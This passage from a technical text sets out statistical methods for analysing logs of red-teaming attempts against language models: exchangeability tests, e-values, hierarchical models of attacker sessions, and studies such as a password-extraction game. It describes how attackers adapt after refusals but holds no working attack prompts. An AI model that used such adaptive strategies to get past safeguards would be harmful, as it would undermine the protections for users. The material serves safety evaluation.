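A small p-value shows that the order of attempts matters, but it doesn't identify the reason. An attacker who planned five attempts at hate followed by five at fraud could also produce a small p-value. To rule out such plans, the analyst can leave the categories in place and shuffle only the results among attempts at the same category in the same session. This variant uses less of the data, because shuffling changes nothing when a session has only one attempt at a category or the same result for every attempt at it. It also assumes that success rates don't change during the session.

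Both versions can miss real reactions, since only 35 pairs follow a success. If the true switching rates were 50% and 40%, even the chi-square test would detect the difference only about one time in five.

### Early and late blocks, and session totals

An analyst can look for drift by comparing the first five attempts of each session with the last five. If the first halves contain 14 of the 40 harmful outputs and the last halves 26, the success rate rises from 14% to 26%. A difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if attempts were independent. Swapping the halves at random within each session gives a p-value that allows for differences between attackers. The analyst should repeat the comparison within each category, because the total also rises when attackers move to easier categories. Comparing early sessions with late ones in the same way can reveal drift over the whole campaign.

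This check fails if attackers stop at their first success. Every session that reaches a sixth attempt then began with five failures, so the rate seems to rise even if nothing has changed.

The last check is whether sessions vary more than the model predicts. With a harm rate of 20%, the number of harmful outputs in ten independent attempts has a variance of 1.6. If the five specialists have 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6 harmful outputs, eight roamers have one each, and the other seven have none, the variance is 7.05, or 4.4 times the prediction. This corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.38 and reduces the effective sample size from 200 to about 45. The p-value is the fraction of random divisions of the 200 results into 20 groups of ten that give a variance at least this large.

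A large variance doesn't show that attackers had different habits from the start, since urn attackers produce it too. If the four checks are independent, running them all at the 5% level can produce at least one false alarm in up to 19% of ordinary logs.

### Testing while the log grows

These p-values are valid if they are calculated once, on a finished log. A team that recalculates them after every session and stops at the first small one will raise too many false alarms. *E-values* solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 5%.

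*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an e-value for testing exchangeability. The analyst specifies how an adaptive attacker might behave, calculates the probability of the observed order under that behavior, and divides it by the average probability over all orders. For the earlier attacker who always switches after a failure, the three orders of two hate successes and one failure have e-values of 1.44, 1.56 and 0, which average 1. E-values from independent sessions can be multiplied, so nine sessions with values of at least 1.44 would give a product above 20.

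Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, give a test that needs no exact description of the attacker. It applies to a sequence with two possible values, such as attempts aimed at hate (H) and fraud (F). The numerator is the probability of the sequence if each category depends on the one before it, averaged over all possible switching rates. The denominator is the highest probability that any fixed mix could give:

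$$R_t = \frac{\dfrac12\cdot\dfrac{B(n_{HH}+\frac12,\;n_{HF}+\frac12)}{B(\frac12,\frac12)}\cdot\dfrac{B(n_{FF}+\frac12,\;n_{FH}+\frac12)}{B(\frac12,\frac12)}}{(n_H/t)^{n_H}\,(n_F/t)^{n_F}}.$$

Here $n_{HF}$ is the number of times fraud follows hate, $n_H$ is the number of attempts at hate, and $B(a,b)=\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$. Suppose an attacker makes 31 attempts, starting and ending with hate, and switches category after 12 of 17 attempts at hate and 12 of 13 at fraud. Then $R_{31}$ is about 28, which is enough to reject exchangeability at the 5% level.

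The false-alarm guarantee holds however often the team checks the result. The test will also eventually detect any attacker whose next category depends only on the current one, unless the attacker settles in one category for good. But no test can detect every departure from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues show that theirs misses a sequence that repeats two hate attempts followed by two fraud attempts, because switching and staying are equally common after each category. They describe an extension that looks further back and allows more categories, with one Dirichlet(1/2) prior for each possible recent history. It needs much more data, because not knowing the switching rates lowers the logarithm of $R_t$ by about $\ln t$ with two outcomes but by about $15 \ln t$ with six. For a short log, it is better to reduce the outcomes to two values first.

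The test also treats its data as one sequence. If the analyst joins 20 sessions end to end, differences between attackers will look like dependence, so each session needs its own $R_t$. For graded results such as severity scores, *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) replaces each new observation with its rank among the earlier ones. Under exchangeability, these ranks are independent of one another.

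Sequential estimates need the same care. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, compare a proposed $\theta_0$ with a Dirichlet prior over all the alternatives:

$$O_n(\theta_0) = \frac{\prod_i\Gamma(\alpha_i+x_i)\,/\,\Gamma(A+n)}{\prod_i\Gamma(\alpha_i)\,/\,\Gamma(A)}\cdot\frac{1}{\prod_i \theta_{0,i}^{x_i}}.$$

If $\theta_0$ is correct, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The values of $\theta_0$ for which the ratio is still below 20 therefore form a 95% region that stays valid however often the analyst checks the log. For total harm in the invented log, with a uniform prior, the region runs from 11.7% to 30.5%. The earlier interval, for an analyst who checks only once, ran from 14.9% to 26.0%.

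This method allows for repeated looks but not for dependence, since Lindon and Malek assume independent attempts with a constant θ. It can still show when that assumption is wrong. In an experiment on two versions of a streaming company's sign-up page, they assumed constant success rates and kept only the values that every interval so far had included. Eventually no value was left, so the rates had changed over time. A red team could check for drift in the same way. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops similar intervals for grouped data, which suit a log of sessions better.

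### When sessions differ

If sessions vary too much, each session $j$ can have its own outcome probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution that all sessions share:

$$\theta_j \sim \text{Dir}(A m_1, \dots, A m_K), \qquad x_j \mid \theta_j \sim \text{Multinomial}(n_j, \theta_j).$$

The $m_i$ are the average outcome probabilities, and $A$ determines how similar the sessions are. The counts in a session again have a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution, but the Dirichlet now describes real variation between attackers, whereas in the forecasts it described uncertainty about a single θ. More data will improve the estimate of $A$ but won't reduce this variation.

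For the log with specialists and roamers, an intraclass correlation of 0.38 gives an $A$ of about 1.6, so a session's harm rate has a Beta(0.33, 1.31) distribution. The standard error of the average harm rate rises from 2.8 to 5.9 percentage points. Under this distribution, a new attacker has a 54% chance of getting at least one harmful output in ten attempts, compared with 89% if attempts were independent with a harm rate of 20%. In the log, 13 of the 20 sessions (65%) had at least one harmful output. The Beta distribution's prediction is closer to this than the independent model's but still 11 percentage points too low, as one would expect with two distinct types of attacker.

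The model also improves estimates for single sessions by pulling them towards the average. An attacker with 7 successes in 10 attempts gets an estimated success rate of 63%, and one with no successes in 10 gets 2.8%. With only 20 sessions, the estimate of $A$ is rough, so an analyst should put a prior on $A$ and average over its possible values.

SABER, a forecasting method by Feng and colleagues, is the two-outcome version of this model, with requests instead of sessions. It assumes that attempts at a request are independent once the request's success rate is known. They tested it on 159 requests with three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. In one combination, 75.2% of the requests succeeded at least once in 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 74.3% from 100 attempts per request, while a simple baseline predicted 63.4%. The baseline uses each request's observed success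 rate, so it gives a request that failed all 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding.

SABER fits the Beta distribution directly to the success counts, which also works if some requests have more attempts than others. When Feng and colleagues gave each request a random number of attempts, the errors grew but stayed well below the baseline's. They did not test attackers who abandon requests that keep failing. In theory the fit should still hold for these attackers, because stopping rules based on the logged results cancel out of the likelihood, as they did for category success rates. The forecast would fail if an attacker's chance of success changed with each refusal.

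A Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed, so Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a fixed share of requests never does. Once the number of attempts per request is large, adding requests helps more than adding attempts.

### The session as the unit

Another approach is to treat attacker sessions as independent draws from the same distribution, but make no assumptions about what happens within a session. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from an online game in which players try to extract a secret password from a language model. A session is one player's attempts at one level, and the player may adapt in any way during it.

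They define the *attacker failure rate* as the share of sessions that never succeed, and *attacks per exploit* as the average number of attacks in the sessions that do. Against GPT-4o-mini with a detailed defensive system prompt, in the general chatbot version of the game, 88% of sessions failed and successful ones took 35.4 attacks on average. A high failure rate does not always come with a high number of attacks per exploit. With another combination of model and defense, 83% of sessions failed, but the successful ones took only 2.0 attacks on average.

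The dataset contains 279,675 attacks in 36,286 sessions by 15,448 players, collected in October and November 2024 (the appendix lists slightly fewer sessions and players). Players had to enter the password to advance, so success didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The game randomly assigned each player a target model, a version of the task, and an order for the three middle levels.

Sessions are still not fully independent, because the average player contributed more than two. This matters more when comparing levels than within a level, where most players appear once. Players reach later levels only by passing earlier ones, and Pfister and colleagues warn that the model probably affects who gets through. A session also ends when the player gives up, so the failure rate depends partly on persistence, and a tedious defense could look strong because players quit.

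In the invented log, 13 successful sessions out of 20 give an estimated success rate of 64% per session, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 83%. The interval is valid for sessions of ten attempts by similar attackers, however much each attacker adapted. Converting it into a rate per attempt or a forecast for sessions of 50 attempts requires a model of what happens within a session. The password game also has only one kind of harm, so its data can't show how attackers move between harm categories.

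### When attackers react to the last result

If switching depends on the last result, the analyst can give each previous state its own Dirichlet prior. The state after an attempt is its category and whether it succeeded. If $n_{uc}$ attempts at category $c$ followed state $u$, the probability of choosing $c$ after $u$ has a posterior mean of

$$\frac{n_{uc} + \alpha_c}{\sum_d (n_{ud} + \alpha_d)}.$$

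With five categories and two results, there are ten states and 40 free probabilities, too many to estimate from 180 pairs. No pair starts with a self-harm success. A simpler version estimates one probability of switching categories after a refusal, another after a success, and one distribution, shared by both cases, for the category attackers switch to. With half a pseudo-count each for switching and staying, the switching probability is 59.9% after a refusal and 20.8% after a success. Each category's success rate keeps its own Beta posterior.

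Dependence can change forecasts substantially. In the multinomial model, the chance that two neighboring attempts both produce hate is $0.09^2$, or 0.8%. If attackers stay in the category after 80% of successes, the chance is $0.09 \times 0.8 \times 0.30$, or 2.2%.

This model has no simple formula for the counts in future attempts, so the analyst has to simulate them:

1. Draw a switching probability for each result and a success rate for each category from their posteriors.
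2. Choose each session's first category according to the first attempts in the log, and draw its result.
3. Draw whether the attacker switches and where to, then the next result, and continue to the end of the session.
4. Add up the outcomes over all the sessions in the forecast, then start again with new draws from the posteriors.

A few thousand repetitions give the predictive distribution. For a new target model, the analyst can change the success rates and let the mix of attempts adjust, which the multinomial model can't do.

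This model would be wrong for the specialists and roamers, because their different habits would look like reactions. If sessions vary too much, each needs its own switching probabilities, drawn from a shared distribution. The model also uses just the last attempt to predict the next, so it doesn't fit an attacker who gives up on a category only after three refusals in a row.

### When rates drift

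If success rates change gradually, old attempts should count for less. One way is to multiply all the parameters by a factor δ below 1 before adding each new session's counts:

$$\alpha^{(t)} = \delta\,\alpha^{(t-1)} + x^{(t)}.$$

Suppose the true harm rate is 10% in the first ten sessions and 30% in the next ten. The table gives the average estimate after all 20 sessions, leaving out the prior:

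| δ | Estimated harm rate | Weight of the log, in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 20% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 24.8% | 88 |
| 0.8 | 28.1% | 49 |

A smaller δ tracks the change more closely but bases the estimate on less data. The analyst can choose δ by testing which of several values best predicts each session from the earlier ones. If the change has a known cause, such as an update to the target on a certain day, splitting the log at that point is better.

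Drift may not matter when the aim is to compare two targets. A variant of Lindon and Malek's method allows success rates to change over time as long as every option's rate changes by the same factor. Suppose organizers randomly assign equal numbers of attempts to two models, and 30 of the 40 harmful outputs come from the first. The estimated success rate against the first model is then three times the rate against the second, even if the attackers doubled both rates along the way. In the sign-up experiment, the assumption of equal proportional change fitted the data, and the company could have chosen the better page after about one week instead of nine. The assumption would fail if attackers learned one model's particular weaknesses.

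### When the attempt mix changes

If the success rates are stable but the mix of attempts changes, the analyst can estimate $\pi$ and $s$ separately, then multiply $s$ by a stated mix $\pi^*$, as in the earlier forecast for mostly fraud attempts.

For an equal mix of the five categories, the invented log gives a total harm rate of 17.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. This estimate adds half a pseudo-count each for success and failure in every category. Two teams whose attackers had different interests can compare their models this way if both use the same $\pi^*$ and their attackers are similarly skilled within each category. A report should state the mix next to the result. The equal mix is easy to understand but gives a fifth of the weight to self-harm, the category with the fewest attempts.

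### Collecting a better log

Organizers can prevent some of these problems when they collect the data. If they assign categories at random, attackers can't move towards the ones that work. If they reset the target between attempts, earlier refusals can't affect its replies. They also need to log every failure, with the attacker, the session, the order of attempts, the assigned category and the version of the target.

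Ford, Van Doren and colleagues followed much of this advice in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026). They gave four models the same 363 harmful scenarios in English and Spanish, with and without images. They refreshed the models between prompts and saved every response, including refusals. Nine people rated each of the 5,808 responses, for a total of 52,272 ratings. The statistical model included a separate effect for each scenario and each rater, similar to using a separate θ for each session, but not for each response. Because the nine ratings of a response all depend on the same text, this omission may have made the published intervals too narrow.

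The log should also include the judge's settings. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested a rule that counts an attack as successful only if a judge returns ten harmful verdicts in a row. With random variation in the judge's answers, success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. When they removed that variation, the number of verdicts made no difference. Some of these comparisons used only ten requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The stricter rule also measures something different, since a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. A log that keeps every verdict lets readers apply either rule.

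Random assignment makes the attempt mix the organizers' choice, so the log no longer reflects what attackers would do if they chose freely, and it can't be used to estimate how often they switch categories after a refusal. If the category changes at every attempt, attackers also can't rephrase a refused request, as real attackers surely would. Assigning a category for three or four attempts in a row at least makes it possible to measure how success changes after a refusal within that category.

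A team could measure success rates by assigning categories in half of its sessions, and let attackers choose in the other half to see how often they try each category and how they switch between categories. If attackers succeeded more often at fraud when they chose it themselves, their choices would reflect skill or knowledge that the log doesn't record. Multiplying the share of fraud attempts in the free sessions by the fraud success rate from the assigned sessions would then underestimate how often attackers who choose freely obtain help with fraud.
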